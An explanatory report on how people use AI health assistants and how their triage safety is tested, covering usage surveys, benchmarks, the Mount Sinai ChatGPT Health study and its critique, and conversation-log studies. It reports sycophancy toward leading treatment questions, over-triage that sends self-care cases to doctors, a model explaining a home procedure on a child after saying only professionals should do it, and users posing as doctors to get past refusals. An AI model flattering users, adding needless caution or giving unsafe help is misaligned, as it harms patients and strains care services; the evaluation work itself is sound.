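# How people use AI health assistants, and how to test the assistants' safety with real users

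## What AI health assistants are and where a consultation can go wrong

An AI health assistant is a chatbot that members of the public ask about their health. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to reply to what users type. Some assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are general products that also answer questions on other subjects, while others are marketed specifically for health. Neither kind requires an appointment, usually no clinician reads the exchange, and the user decides alone what to do about the answer.

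AI health assistants are hard to test because a patient benefits only if the model gets the right details and gives the right advice, and the patient follows it. Doctors can ask a model medical questions, but that tests only whether it knows medicine.

### The products on offer

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, a space within ChatGPT, to a small group of early users on 7 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), these users could connect apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal and, in the United States, their medical records. They could then ask about a test result or prepare for a doctor's visit. The space kept its health information apart from their other chats.

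More than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the separate health space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). So when the company began a general US release on 23 July, for adults on free and paid plans, it let users draw on their connected records in any conversation. (Plaintiffs had gone to court the day before to block the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026).) A study of the health space alone would have missed most of the early users' health conversations.

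Microsoft previewed its own version, Copilot Health, in March 2026, and offers it to American subscribers of Microsoft 365. Amazon's assistant, Health AI, can also connect a user to a clinician at One Medical, Amazon's primary-care company, and request a repeat prescription. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026) reported a partnership that lets patients ask Claude about their own records. In China, Ant Group said its health app AQ had 15 million monthly users and received more than 5 million health questions a day in late 2025. Fintech News Hong Kong reported that the app had passed 100 million users by February 2026, though that figure seems to count everyone who had ever used it rather than monthly users.

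OpenAI and Microsoft both state that their health products are not for diagnosis or treatment, and Amazon states the same of Health AI when no care provider is involved. Yet Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* lists what your symptoms might mean and what kind of care to look for among the topics to discuss, and Amazon offers help in deciding on next steps. Working out what kind of care a symptom needs is a clinical task called triage, and a disclaimer does not stop people from using a chatbot for it.

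### How many people ask

The largest usage figures come from the companies, and nobody outside can check them. OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health in January 2026, and more than 300 million in July. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, cited 50 million health queries a day in Axios' *Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool* (2026). OpenAI's health category is broad, and its examples include exercise routines and choosing an insurance plan as well as symptoms.

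Surveys give a better idea of how many people rely on the answers. Probably the best for 2026 is the Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 American adults. Its report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults a few months earlier and found similar results. In that poll, 32% had asked a chatbot about physical or mental health in the past year, and 16% had used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care.

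A West Health–Gallup poll from late 2025 found that roughly a quarter of adults had used an AI tool for health in the previous 30 days (PBS, 2026). A survey by the research firm Rock Health put the share of users at 32%, double the year before, according to HIT Consultant.

Surveys disagree about whether the use of chatbots for health varies with income and education. HIT Consultant reports that the Rock Health survey found no meaningful differences by either. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and 44% of graduates did, compared with 23% of those with no education beyond high school. These gaps are too wide to be sampling noise, so the two surveys must have reached different groups or asked different questions. Use also differs by age, with 44% of adults under 30 using chatbots for health, compared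 with 17% of those over 65.

Some users have few other ways to get medical advice. In KFF's poll, 19% of users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for asking AI, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the latter reason.

### Five links and one headache

In a consultation with an assistant, the person notices something, chooses what to type, gets a reply or a question from the model, interprets it, and acts. An invented case shows how each of these five steps can go wrong.

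Daniel, who is 46, is unloading the dishwasher when pain spreads up the back of his head. Within a minute it is the worst headache he has ever had, and he gets out his phone. A headache that peaks this fast can be a sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed over the surface of the brain, and anyone who has one needs to go to hospital immediately.

He knows how much the pain hurts, but he may never notice the detail that matters, which is how quickly it built. He could perhaps work out whether it took one minute or forty if somebody asked him, but nobody has, and he has had migraines before, so he assumes this is another one.

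*Typing.* Suppose he did notice. He now has to write a message with one eye shut against the light, and what he writes is that he has a really bad headache, the ibuprofen isn't working, and can he take paracetamol as well? It is a perfectly reasonable question and the sudden onset isn't in it. Connected medical records would not put it there, since they hold last year's blood tests and not the last ten minutes. They might even hurt. Microsoft's own example of useful background is a history of migraines for a question about a headache. For most headaches that would help, but for Daniel's it could tilt the reply towards the wrong explanation. (This is a guess about one case, though a tester could check it easily enough.)

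When a user in pain asks about paracetamol, the model can answer correctly and stop, or it can ask how quickly the pain came on. Asking for missing details like this is called context-seeking. OpenAI lists it among the things it is working to improve, and Amazon describes Health AI asking follow-up questions to an asthma patient with a cough. Users who give a full description may still get a bad reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford randomised study, reports that two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

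*Interpreting.* Suppose the reply is decent. It covers tension headache, then migraine, and in its third paragraph a bleed, with a line about going to hospital if the pain started suddenly. Daniel recognises the word migraine and puts the phone down, even though the correct advice was on his screen.

*Acting.* He may also read the whole answer, understand it, and still not go to the hospital. It is eleven at night, an ambulance may cost him money, and he'd rather see how he feels in the morning. The people in KFF's poll who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a provider face the cost of care again when the assistant correctly advises them to get it.

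If each of the five links in the chain holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain holds 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. Making the model's link perfect raises that only to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. These numbers are invented, and the links aren't really independent, because the model's replies affect what the user does. If a reply includes a question about how fast the pain began, Daniel can add a detail he left out, and possibly one he hadn't noticed. A reply with the urgent sentence at the top is easier to interpret. A better model could therefore help a good deal more than the multiplication suggests, but only if it is better at drawing out details and making its replies easy to interpret, and a score on medical questions doesn't show whether it is.

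### What a test can reach

Testers mostly use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients' cases. A vignette of Daniel's evening, for example, would be a paragraph giving his age, symptoms and medical history. The task is usually triage, which means deciding how urgently a health problem needs care and from whom. The resulting course of action is called the disposition. Bean and colleagues offered five dispositions, fitted to the British health system: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department, and an ambulance.

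To mark the answers, testers need a gold standard, the answer that a panel of clinicians fixed in advance as correct. In the Oxford study, three doctors rewrote each vignette until they agreed unanimously on its disposition. Under-triage is choosing or advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is choosing or advising more urgent care than it needs. Both terms apply to the assistant's advice and to the person's decision, which can differ. If the assistant correctly sends Daniel to hospital but he goes to bed instead, his decision is still under-triage.

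The designs therefore differ mainly in whose answer the tester scores. In a model-alone test, the model gets the whole case directly, and the tester scores the model's answer. In a user test, people use the assistant, and the tester scores their decisions.

| Link | Model-alone test | User test with vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Noticing | Not covered; the vignette lists the symptoms | Hardly covered; participants read the symptoms instead of feeling them |
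| 2. Typing | Not covered; the tester supplies the case | Covered |
| 3. Replying or asking | Reply covered; asking seldom, since little is missing | Covered |
| 4. Interpreting | Not covered | Covered |
| 5. Acting | Not covered | A stated choice only |

Noticing symptoms is the hardest link to test. Bean and colleagues partly addressed this by adding unnecessary details about lifestyle and medical history to their vignettes, so that participants had to pick out what mattered. But a vignette can't show whether a man at his dishwasher would have noticed how quickly the pain came on. Testing that requires participants with health problems of their own. The last link has a similar gap. Ticking "ambulance" on a form is easier than calling one, so researchers have to follow people up afterwards to find out what they did.

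### Why both directions of error count

Under-triage is the error people fear, with good reason, since Daniel may die if he has a bleed and stays at home. But a test that counted only missed emergencies would give full marks to an assistant that told everybody to call an ambulance. Bean and colleagues point out that developers may have an incentive to make their assistants too cautious, because cautious advice looks safer for the company that gives it. They want researchers to watch for health services filling up with unnecessary requests.

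How quickly the services would fill depends on how rare the emergencies are. If 10,000 people ask an assistant about a headache and ten of them have a brain bleed, an assistant that misses a fifth of the bleeds will miss two people. If it also sends 5% of the others to hospital, about 500 people will go who didn't need to, and they will wait in the same queue as the eight whose bleeds it caught. If the developer made the assistant less cautious, so that it raised half as many false alarms but missed one more bleed, there would be about 250 fewer unnecessary visits, but one more person could die or suffer brain damage. Most people would refuse that trade, but at a hospital already turning ambulances away, the unnecessary visits might harm other patients too.

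The same assistant can also err in both directions. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes a model-alone test in which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, gave ChatGPT Health 960 scenarios made by varying 60 vignettes. It under-triaged about half of the emergencies and got 35% of the non-urgent cases wrong, where the likely mistake is too much alarm. Isaac Kohane of Harvard, who took no part in the study, said the danger lies at the extremes, "where judgment separates missed emergencies from needless alarm". A single accuracy figure doesn't show this pattern, because it counts a missed emergency and a needless trip to hospital as equal errors. Bean and colleagues reported the two rates separately for that reason.

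## Tests that use questions and cases written by experts

Most published scores for medical AI come from tests of the model alone, partly because a tester can run a thousand cases on a new model without recruiting anyone. But the score depends heavily on who wrote the cases and what form of answer the tester accepts, and readers can't tell either from the percentage alone.

### Exam questions and marking schemes

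The best-known exam test is MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams in the United States and elsewhere. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. An exam question about Daniel would describe a 46-year-old man with a severe headache and include the detail he left out of his message, that the pain peaked within a minute. One of the options would be a CT scan of his head.

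Models now score so close to the top on traditional tests of medical knowledge that the scores hardly separate one model from another, according to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). In the Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues, MedQA scores were also a poor guide to how well people did when using the same models.

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, uses a marking scheme instead of multiple-choice options. OpenAI had 262 physicians list types of situation and turned these into 5,000 synthetic conversations (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. Physicians have written criteria for that reply, with points for what it should contain and penalties for what it shouldn't. Another language model checks the reply against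 these criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

For example, a marking scheme for replies to Daniel's message about paracetamol might give 10 points for telling him to go to hospital if the pain came on suddenly, 7 for asking how fast it came on and 3 for the right dose, and take off 5 for telling him it's a migraine. A reply that gave the right dose and the hospital advice would score 13 points out of 20, or 65%, while one that gave the right dose but told him it's a migraine would score −2.

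Unlike a multiple-choice question, a scheme like this can reward a model for seeking context. But the conversation stops at the model's reply, so a question about how fast Daniel's pain came on earns 7 points without showing whether he would have answered it. The hospital warning earns the same 10 points in the third paragraph as in the first line, unless a physician wrote a criterion about its placement.

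Models tend to score lower on tests of clinical practice than on tests of knowledge. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a review of 39 benchmarks in which models scored 84–90% on knowledge and 45–69% on practice.

### Cases that the model has to investigate

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which the model had to ask for the information it needed. The company turned 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step simulations. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents, acting as a panel of doctors, to question the simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

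MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Without reference materials, the physicians got 22% right, according to Park's *Better than a Doctor* (2026), a Korean news report. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

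*Microsoft launches AI medical diagnosis system* (2026), a Chinese report from ifeng, points out that hospitals normally refer cases as hard as the journal's to specialists, but Microsoft's comparison included no specialists. According to the report, much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best.

These are strong results, and they bear on the third link in Daniel's chain, because a system has to work out what to ask to score 83%. But asking is easier in a simulation. The simulated patient doesn't misunderstand the question or give up, and the system can order a scan when questions aren't enough, which a chatbot on Daniel's phone can't do. The system also had to name the disease, while Daniel mainly needs to know whether to leave the house to get care. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*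 (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Park reports that Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

### Doctors' questions to specialists

Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark measures harm instead of accuracy. Its cases are arguably more realistic than exam questions because they come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. The team chose 100 cases across ten specialties and changed details so that nobody could recognise the patients. They also made ten variants of each case by altering things that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

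NOHARM's cases describe real patients, but clinicians wrote them. For each case, one doctor decided what was relevant, and others added missing details where they thought a reader would need them. The benchmark therefore can't show how a model responds to a patient's own account.

For each case, the team listed the actions a doctor might take, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as potentially severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

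Wu and colleagues found potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Doing nothing would have produced such errors in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

The 24.6% doesn't mean that a quarter of patients would come to harm. The automatic grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might well supply. A member of the public probably wouldn't, so omissions may matter more in a chatbot for patients than in a tool for doctors.

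Every model also did worse on the variants, although physicians had chosen the changes because they made no difference to the right advice. This matters for ordinary users, who often add irrelevant details when they describe their own symptoms.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote management plans for the cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians often left out good recommendations from the model, and they still scored below the leading models working alone. Patients probably won't use all of a model's good advice either, since even board-certified physicians didn't.

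Draelos and colleagues instead put 222 questions from patients to four models and found that 5% to 13% of the answers were unsafe, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). These figures are not comparable with NOHARM's, because the two teams defined harm differently and tested different models.

### Triage before ChatGPT Health

Vignette triage tests are simpler to mark because the tester only compares the model's triage advice with the gold standard. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well different tools, and people without them, triage cases.

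Symptom checkers, older apps that typically ask the user a fixed series of questions, were right between 11.5% and 90.0% of the time. Language models were right between 57.8% and 76.0% of the time, and laypeople on their own between 47.3% and 62.4%.

The language models' apparent modest lead over laypeople did not extend to self-care cases or emergencies. The models got 94.1% of the non-urgent cases right, but only 10.8% of the cases that needed only self-care, compared with 35.6% for laypeople. They were sending nearly everyone with a trivial complaint to a doctor. In emergencies the models scored 66.7% and laypeople 67.9%, a negligible difference, especially since the studies didn't all use the same cases.

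The models were from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, so the figures are poor evidence about current assistants, but the review's criticism of the methods is more relevant today. Kopka and colleagues found that 17 of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one area, most often because the researchers had used invented, clear-cut cases. Several teams reused the same 45 vignettes. No study of language models had patients type in their own symptoms.

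The symptom checker Symptomate scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another. The app may have changed between the two, but such a wide gap suggests that the scores depended heavily on each study's cases and marking.

### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing ChatGPT Health on 9 January 2026, two days after OpenAI opened it. They had written 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results.

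Three physicians used published guidelines to sort the resulting 60 vignettes into four levels of urgency, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. They accepted only one level as correct for half the vignettes, and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline cases.

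The team then varied each patient's race and gender, whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as a lack of insurance or transport stood in the way of care. Each of these four factors had two settings, which made 16 combinations for each vignette and 960 prompts in total. The team entered each prompt in a new conversation.

The vignettes with a single right answer gave these results.

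| Right level | Scenarios | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

(The 35% that TechTarget gave as the error rate for non-urgent cases is in fact the share that ChatGPT Health got right.)

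**Emergencies.** The 51.6% is 33 misses out of 64 replies. All 64 replies were to one of two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, which is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. In all 33 misses, 28 of which were for asthma, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for twelve hours, and four uses of an inhaler have brought only partial relief. In the version with objective data, the patient's carbon dioxide is slightly raised. ChatGPT Health identified this as an early sign of breathing trouble, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB that the problem was with more complicated cases that have an "element of time" (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*,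 2026).

One of the journal's reviewers objected that two scenarios were very few for such a claim. The team responded by adding four textbook emergencies, namely stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those prompts right. Pooling the six emergencies gives 33 misses in 192, or about 17%. That isn't the true rate either, since nobody picked the six to match the emergencies that users actually have. (The additional prompts also ran on 27 January, possibly on a newer version of the product.)

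The reviewer also pointed out that changing a patient's race or gender hardly affected the answers to the 960 prompts, so running each vignette 16 times mostly repeated the same test. For emergencies, the useful sample size is closer to two than to 64.

**Mild cases.** The assistant often over-triaged when it had only symptoms and history, telling 95.3% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, compared with 34.4% when it also had objective data. It told a patient with a three-day sore throat to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, a repost of an NBC News story. Most people with a sore throat have no laboratory results, so the higher figure is probably more relevant, although it is based on four scenarios.

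A relative's remark playing down the symptoms was the only one of the four factors with a statistically significant effect, and only in the borderline cases. The recommendation differed from the baseline answer in 13.3% of replies with such a remark and 3.3% without one, an odds ratio of 11.7. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, so the remark seems to have made the answers less stable more than it made them less cautious. Nearly all the changed recommendations stayed within the range that the physicians had accepted.

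The remark had no significant effect in the clear cases where under-triage could do the most harm. Race and gender had no significant effect either, but the study found too few errors to rule out a sizeable racial difference.

**Crisis messages.** ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner for 988, the American suicide and crisis line, when a user is at risk. The researchers tested it with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Each scenario again had two versions, and each of these 14 vignettes was tested in 16 combinations, for a total of 224 prompts. The banner appeared for only four of the vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared every time the patient described only symptoms and history, but never when the message also included normal laboratory results.

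In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the counts don't really show a pattern that clear. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 replies to patients who had identified a suicide method, in 23 of 96 replies to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and in 2 of 32 replies to the patient with passive suicidal thoughts. All 23 alerts for patients with active thoughts but no method came from one scenario. "Erratic" is a better word, and that is still a serious fault, because an alert that disappears when somebody pastes in a normal blood test isn't responding to danger.

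### A letter or a sentence

Word & Brown report that OpenAI welcomed the research but said it didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health or how the company designed it to work, which is for users to add context over several messages. OpenAI also said that only a limited number of people had access at the time and that it was still working on safety.

The prompts ruled out that kind of conversation. In every prompt, the assistant had to rely only on the information in the message, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. A reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and sorting the replies into levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters, which are easier to reproduce, and acknowledged the limitation. They did not try other wordings of the prompts.

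They also argued that although the vignettes were artificial, the error rates were probably a lower bound. The vignettes were complete and clearly written, and an assistant that misses half the emergencies under good conditions is unlikely to do better under bad ones. But while a real message usually contains less information than a vignette, a real assistant can ask about what's missing. The first difference makes the test too easy and the second makes it too hard, and which effect is larger still has to be measured.

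Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, of Macquarie University in Sydney, began that work in the spring of 2026. They have since added a co-author and a larger experiment, and the current version is Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They also added the word "only" to the title, which had previously attributed triage failure to the format and "not model capability".

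The researchers' original experiment tested five general-purpose models on 17 scenarios. The models chose the right level 63.6% of the time in the Mount Sinai exam format, and 70.1% of the time when the researchers sent patient-style messages and let the models answer in their own words.

The asthma case gave the most striking result. The researchers kept its content the same and ran it 25 times in each of two answer formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs when it had to pick a lettered answer, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Both Claude models answered correctly in every run in both formats.

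There are good reasons to be cautious about this finding. Language models wrote the scenarios under a physician's direction, and the ketoacidosis case was much more obvious than Mount Sinai's. Each test was still a single message. The team couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia. When they tried the original Mount Sinai prompts for the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis cases, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 32 times and Claude Opus did so 16 times. Removing the exam instructions didn't shift the answers in a consistent direction.

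The newer experiment deals with several of these problems. It used all 60 original vignettes and six models. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, keeping every fact, and a physician checked the rewrites. The researchers then compared four combinations of wording and answer.

| Wording | Answer | Right level, all 60 vignettes | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
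| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Here patient-style messages with free answers did slightly worse than the exam format, the reverse of the original finding. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say that the general claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage no longer holds.

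The last column is hard to interpret because the under-triage marks don't match what the models wrote. Every free-text emergency reply that counted as under-triage was marked C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, though, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or there was no way to take them. The scale has no level for "today", and the two language models that marked the replies were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so "today" became C. When the researchers asked the tested models to answer the same patient-style message with a letter from the scale, they chose D every time.

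The models rated the urgency of the symptom-only asthma case below the gold standard in every format, including the original one, so Mount Sinai's main finding does recur in other models. It's less clear whether that rating is an error. Ramaswamy told NBC that "any doctor" would send the study's emergency patients to the emergency department, but the physician who audited the Australian results disagreed about the asthma patient. That was only one physician, and a co-author of the critique, but the disagreement matters because 28 of the 33 misses depend on this gold standard.

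The Australian team has the stronger argument on the narrow question of measurement. The 51.6% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and newspapers shouldn't have treated it as one. Changing the instructions can change a score substantially. GPT-5.3 Instant got 74.2% of the patient-style messages right in free text, and 90.0% in a single run when the researchers told it to reason like a frontline clinician and choose one of four dispositions.

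But the critique doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The team behind it tested other models, and their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The critique also doesn't apply to the crisis banners, which either appeared or didn't, whatever letter the assistant chose. Mount Sinai showed that the product, as it stood in January, would tell someone with worsening asthma to wait a day or two if that person wanted a quick answer without questions, as some users do.

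In the newer experiment, about 60% of the free-text replies made the advice conditional on information the model hadn't been given, such as a ketone reading, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. Both teams scored only the model's reply, before the patient had taken the reading or answered the question.

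## Records of real conversations and how people phrase health questions

The patient-style messages in the Australian experiment kept every fact of the case, but real users rarely include them all. To see what people type, researchers study logs, which are stored conversations between users and assistants. They can't tell from logs how wording alone affects the answer, because people who word things differently usually have different problems too. Other researchers have therefore run experiments that change the wording of the same case.

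### Eleven thousand conversations

*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) presents HealthChat-11K, about 11,000 real conversations in which people asked a chatbot about health. The conversations come from two public collections of a million chats each. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors try out and compare models, and WildChat-1M comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep their chats.

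The team first used the collections' own labels to drop toxic and non-English conversations. They then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to remove conversations that weren't about health, along with homework, fiction and sexual content, which left about 37,000. A second prompt, with examples of what to reject, cut these to 16,000. The team removed about 500 more, some by hand and others because they closely resembled known bad examples, and then about 2,000 duplicates. Finally, they dropped any conversation in which more than half of the user's messages were unrelated to seeking health information.

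An annotator with public health expertise checked Gemini's decisions on 300 conversations and agreed with 85% of its choices to keep a conversation, so perhaps one in seven of those kept doesn't belong in the set. Well-read patients are hard to tell from students, and some users pretend to be doctors to get around a model's refusals.

Two clinicians helped the team design a coding scheme. Each conversation gets one of 21 specialties, such as cardiology, and each message gets one or more codes for what the user is doing: giving context, requesting information, managing the conversation (by disagreeing, for example) or going off topic. A message that lists dizziness and a runny nose and asks what's wrong gets separate codes for the main complaint, the other symptoms and the request for a cause. Gemini assigned these codes as well. A human annotator agreed with 84% of them. A second annotator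 checked ten examples of each code and found at least eight correct every time. The codes are accurate enough to show broad patterns, but not small differences between codes.

The messages are short, averaging 24 tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads), or roughly 18 English words. Daniel's question about ibuprofen and paracetamol would be about that long. Users sent a single message in 55% of the conversations, two or three in 27%, and four or more in 18%.

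Requests for information were almost four times as common as any other kind of message, including messages that gave the model some context. Mental health conversations were a partial exception, since users often began by describing the problem. A vignette, by contrast, contains a paragraph of context followed by one question.

Some users supply the context only later in the conversation. One asked how to lower a lab value and only afterwards mentioned that a clinician had said the cause was genetic and nothing could be done about it. Paruchuri and colleagues give examples of this pattern but don't report how often it occurs. In the 55% of conversations with only one message, users never added the context they had left out.

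The team also looked for leading questions, which contain the answer the user hopes for. For example, a user might ask whether a named drug will work for a condition instead of asking which drug works best. Leading questions can elicit sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want. Using a separate Gemini prompt, the team classified about 23% of the messages that sought a treatment recommendation as leading. The prompt's classifications were correct in 88 of 100 checked cases.

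Many of these questions are harmless, because the named drug may well be the right one. Two clinicians judged a random sample of 75. One found 26 inappropriate and the other 28, but only 18 (24% of the sample) were inappropriate according to both. They disagreed about another 18. These counts give a kappa of about 0.48, compared with 0.90 for the physicians who sorted the Mount Sinai vignettes by urgency. The tasks differ, but as one would expect, doctors agree less about real questions than about cases written to fit a guideline.

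Together, these figures suggest that in about one in twenty treatment messages, the user asks a model to approve something that both clinicians would reject. Some users asked for the right dose of a herb or supplement that isn't an accepted treatment. In one conversation, a parent wanted to carry out a procedure on their child at home. The model replied that only professionals should do it, and then explained how to do it.

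### Half a million Copilot conversations

Microsoft has far more conversations than any public collection contains. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with the consumer version of Copilot from January 2026. About 22% came from the United States, and only about 45% were in English.

A language model sorted the conversations by purpose, using twelve categories defined by clinicians at the company. The largest category was general information, with over 40% of conversations. Nearly one in five conversations were about personal symptoms, test results or conditions. Of these, a third were about something new or unexpected, and in 13% the user asked for a plain explanation of a lab or scan result.

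The personal share is probably an underestimate. Someone who asks about the side effects of metformin may be curious or may have just taken it, and the classifier counts both as general information. New Year's resolutions may have inflated the number of questions about diet and fitness in January.

One in seven of the questions about symptoms and conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, parent or partner. This adds a step to Daniel's chain, because a mother asking about her baby can report only what she sees and may have to guess if the assistant asks where it hurts. A test would miss this problem if every participant played the patient.

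Personal questions, including those about symptoms and emotional problems, were more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. They were also more common on phones, where only general information questions outnumbered symptom questions. On desktop computers, people more often wanted help with academic work or medical paperwork. Axios, in *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026), called the phone questions more urgent, but the study sorted questions by purpose and didn't rate their urgency.

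To protect privacy, software first removed names, addresses and other identifying details. A language model then wrote a short English summary of each conversation, and the researchers analysed only the summaries. The summaries left out typos, vague descriptions and leading phrases, and more than half were of conversations in languages other than English. The study therefore shows what people ask but not how they word it. A summary of Daniel's message might read "user asks about combining painkillers for a headache", which wouldn't show whether he had written one line or a page.

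### What the logs leave out

If Daniel's chat were in HealthChat-11K, a clinician reading it would find a sensible question about two painkillers and probably a sensible answer. Daniel never typed how fast the pain came on, so the log wouldn't include it. It also wouldn't show whether he had a bleed or what he did next. The single-message conversations must come from a mix of people who got what they needed, people who gave up and people who went straight to hospital, and their logs may look identical.

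Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in the Copilot data, which included queries but not whether anyone sought care or got better. Paruchuri and colleagues mostly analyzed the users' messages rather than the replies, because some of the models were already years old.

Logs also leave out people who keep their chats private. Paruchuri and colleagues expect users to be more restrained if they know their messages will go into a public dataset. Somebody worried about a sexually transmitted infection may well have asked elsewhere, so the collections probably contain too few of the questions people find hardest to ask a doctor. The Copilot study didn't depend on volunteers, but it covers only one company's users, and nobody outside the company can examine the conversations.

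### The same case in different words

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took 61 cancer cases and 147 Reddit posts and changed each in nine ways meant to keep the medical facts the same. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, put the text in capitals or lower case, made the tone anxious or dramatic, and swapped or removed the patient's gender.

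Four models answered each version. Another model recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. Models often change their advice even when somebody repeats a question word for word, so the researchers measured how much more often the advice changed when the wording did too. These are some of the results for managing at home, in percentage points above the rate of change for questions repeated word for word.

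| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Anxious, uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The lower-case row is perhaps the most worrying, since many people type that way on a phone. When the text had extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

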